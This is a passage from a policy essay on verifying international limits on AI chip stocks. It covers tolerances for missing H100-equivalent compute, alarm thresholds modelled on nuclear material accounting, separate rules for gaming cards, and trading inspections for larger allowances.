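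This is evidence that regulators can apply both kinds of limit at once. But Part 74 is designed to catch dishonest employees, including two who work together, and the NRC can inspect the plants and go to court. In a chip agreement, the government itself might be hiding the chips.

### A higher alarm level without a larger permitted amount

Negotiators could use the same division for chips. Suppose every state is allowed 1,000 H100e unaccounted for, but each state's alarm level depends on the accuracy of its count. If State A's count had an error of 0.1% of its stock, its alarm level would again be 16,450 H100e.

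That would spare State A constant false alarms, but State C would object that a limit of 1,000 means little if the alarm is set so high. It would also give State A a reason to keep poor records.

The NRC's limit on measurement error suggests a remedy. A chip agreement could require the standard deviation of each count to be no more than 0.01% of the stock or 50 H100e, whichever is larger. With one independent error per hundred records, State C's standard deviation would be 31 H100e, or 0.03% of its stock, so it would pass only because of the 50 H100e allowance. State A would pass with 315 H100e, provided that it also cut its shared bias to just under 0.01%.

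| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted amount | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Largest standard deviation allowed | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Alarm level | 1,645 | 165 | 82 |
| Loss detectable 95% of the time | 3,290 | 329 | 165 |

State A could still lose 1,000 H100e and have only a 26% chance of setting off the alarm in any one count. In States B and C, the alarm would almost certainly go off, and their governments would have to explain a gap that might be legal. Those governments could reasonably call that unfair, so the agreement should state that setting off the alarm does not amount to an accusation.

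It would also need deadlines, since nuclear inspectors have left some gaps unresolved for years. Under Part 74, an operator can close an alarm by finding a clerical error or another specific cause, or by showing that nothing is missing. If the estimated loss exceeds five formula kilograms, the operator must normally suspend the related processing until it finishes investigating. A chip agreement could instead suspend a state's chip imports, which would put pressure on State A without switching off its data centres. That would be less effective against a state that made its own chips, unless the suspension also covered new domestic chips.

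### Separate limits for accelerators and gaming cards

A single limit would not suit both accelerators and gaming cards, which are mostly in people's homes. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether somebody could use such cards to break an agreement. Parties that wanted to account for gaming cards could set a limit on missing accelerators and a different kind of limit on the cards.

For accelerators, States A, B and C would have the capped allowances of 3,000, 1,000 and 100. For cards, the parties would estimate how many each country has and expect to lose track of many of them. If ownership followed GDP and a tenth of the cards were untraceable, State A would have 150,000 H100e of untraced cards, State B 100,000 and State C 10,000. An allowance for cards could therefore grow with the economy, as long as nobody gathered more than 16 H100e of them in one place without registering them.

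Setting separate tolerances for consumer cards and accelerators would keep gamers' cards from using up the tolerance for accelerators. Film studios and universities with many workstation cards would object to registering them, and manufacturers would have a reason to design powerful chips that just qualified as consumer cards. The parties could reduce that incentive by defining the classes by performance instead of by the seller's label.

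Better algorithms would be harder to deal with. If the threshold of 16 H100e had to fall by a factor of three each year, it would be about 0.6 H100e after three years, or six cards that are each a tenth as fast as an H100. Inspectors would then need to know about some hobbyists' home computers. Scher and colleagues expect that, on such a trend, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that any verification system that wasn't draconian would last only a few years. Separate limits can postpone this, but only a slowdown in algorithmic progress could prevent it.

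### A tolerance that shrinks as records improve

An agreement needs a tolerance at the start mainly because of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip is tracked from the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when a state joins. Records of existing chips could also improve a lot. Looking only at large sites, Epoch AI has so far identified the buildings that house 15% of the world's stock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges a chip registry feasible in the near term.

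The parties could therefore start with a generous tolerance and reduce it every year, but halving the percentage each year would not be enough if stocks grew 2.6-fold a year. State A's permitted amount would still rise from 10,000 to about 22,000 in three years, State B's from 1,000 to 2,200, and State C's from 100 to 220.

Basing the percentage on the stock each state had when it signed would work better. If the tolerance halved each year, the permitted amounts after three years would be 1,250, 125 and about 12. New chips would have no tolerance, so a state could not increase its allowance by buying more.

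State A would probably say that this schedule was too fast. Rahman points out that current chips lack tools such as location checks and time-limited licences, and that owners cannot add them later unless the chips already have suitable firmware. Many types of chip will lack these tools for their whole useful lives. Suppose State A starts with 10,000 old chips missing, and they wear out evenly over five years. After three years, 4,000 would still work, and State A would have to find 2,750 of them or exceed its limit.

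The schedule might be too slow for State A's rivals. The permitted amount halves each year while the cap falls by two-thirds, so after three years State A's 1,250 would be more than ten times the cap of 111. The tolerance would shrink as fast as officials could improve their records, but the danger from each missing chip would grow faster. The parties could apply whichever limit was lower, though State A might then be unable to comply.

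Governments might also postpone the reductions. The United States and Russia both missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and a government that had not found its missing chips would have a similar excuse. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Trial counts at that stage would help negotiators estimate a realistic pace before they wrote a schedule into the treaty.

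### A larger tolerance in return for more inspection

State A might offer to accept more inspections in exchange for a larger tolerance. The AI Diffusion rule made a comparable trade, letting countries import more chips if they gave the US government security assurances. The parties could start by setting each state's tolerance at 0.1% of its chip stock, capped at 1,000 H100e, and triple it for any state that let inspectors visit any building at short notice. If all three states agreed, the tolerance would rise from 1,000 to 3,000 H100e for States A and B, and from 100 to 300 for State C.

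This is attractive because inspectors could enter unregistered buildings. But State C would accept the same intrusion as State A and get only 200 extra H100e in return, and military officials in States A and B would worry about spying.

The trade would fail if it covered only inspections of declared data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors can check how owners use chips only if they already monitor those chips. Inspectors would probably know about large clusters, but a cheating state might use small secret data centres. If State A allowed cameras in every declared data centre, inspectors would still learn nothing about 3,000 chips kept elsewhere.

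Even visits to undeclared buildings would have to be very effective to offset a larger allowance. Suppose inspectors normally fail to find a hidden site 70% of the time. If the allowance tripled, they would have to cut that failure rate to about 23% to keep the average amount of undetected compute the same, and a state that escaped detection would still have three times as many chips. The search would also get harder as the same compute needs less power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site with 3,000 H100e that needs about 3 megawatts today would need about 0.7 megawatts in three years.

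A state could also accept the inspectors, build up a reserve within its larger allowance and then expel them. It would still have the chips after losing the allowance.

The parties could reward openness without raising the tolerance. If a state accepted short-notice visits, its companies could be allowed to sell or move chips at two days' notice instead of the 14 in MIRI's draft. That would be worth more to State A's companies than raising the tolerance by another 2,000 chips.
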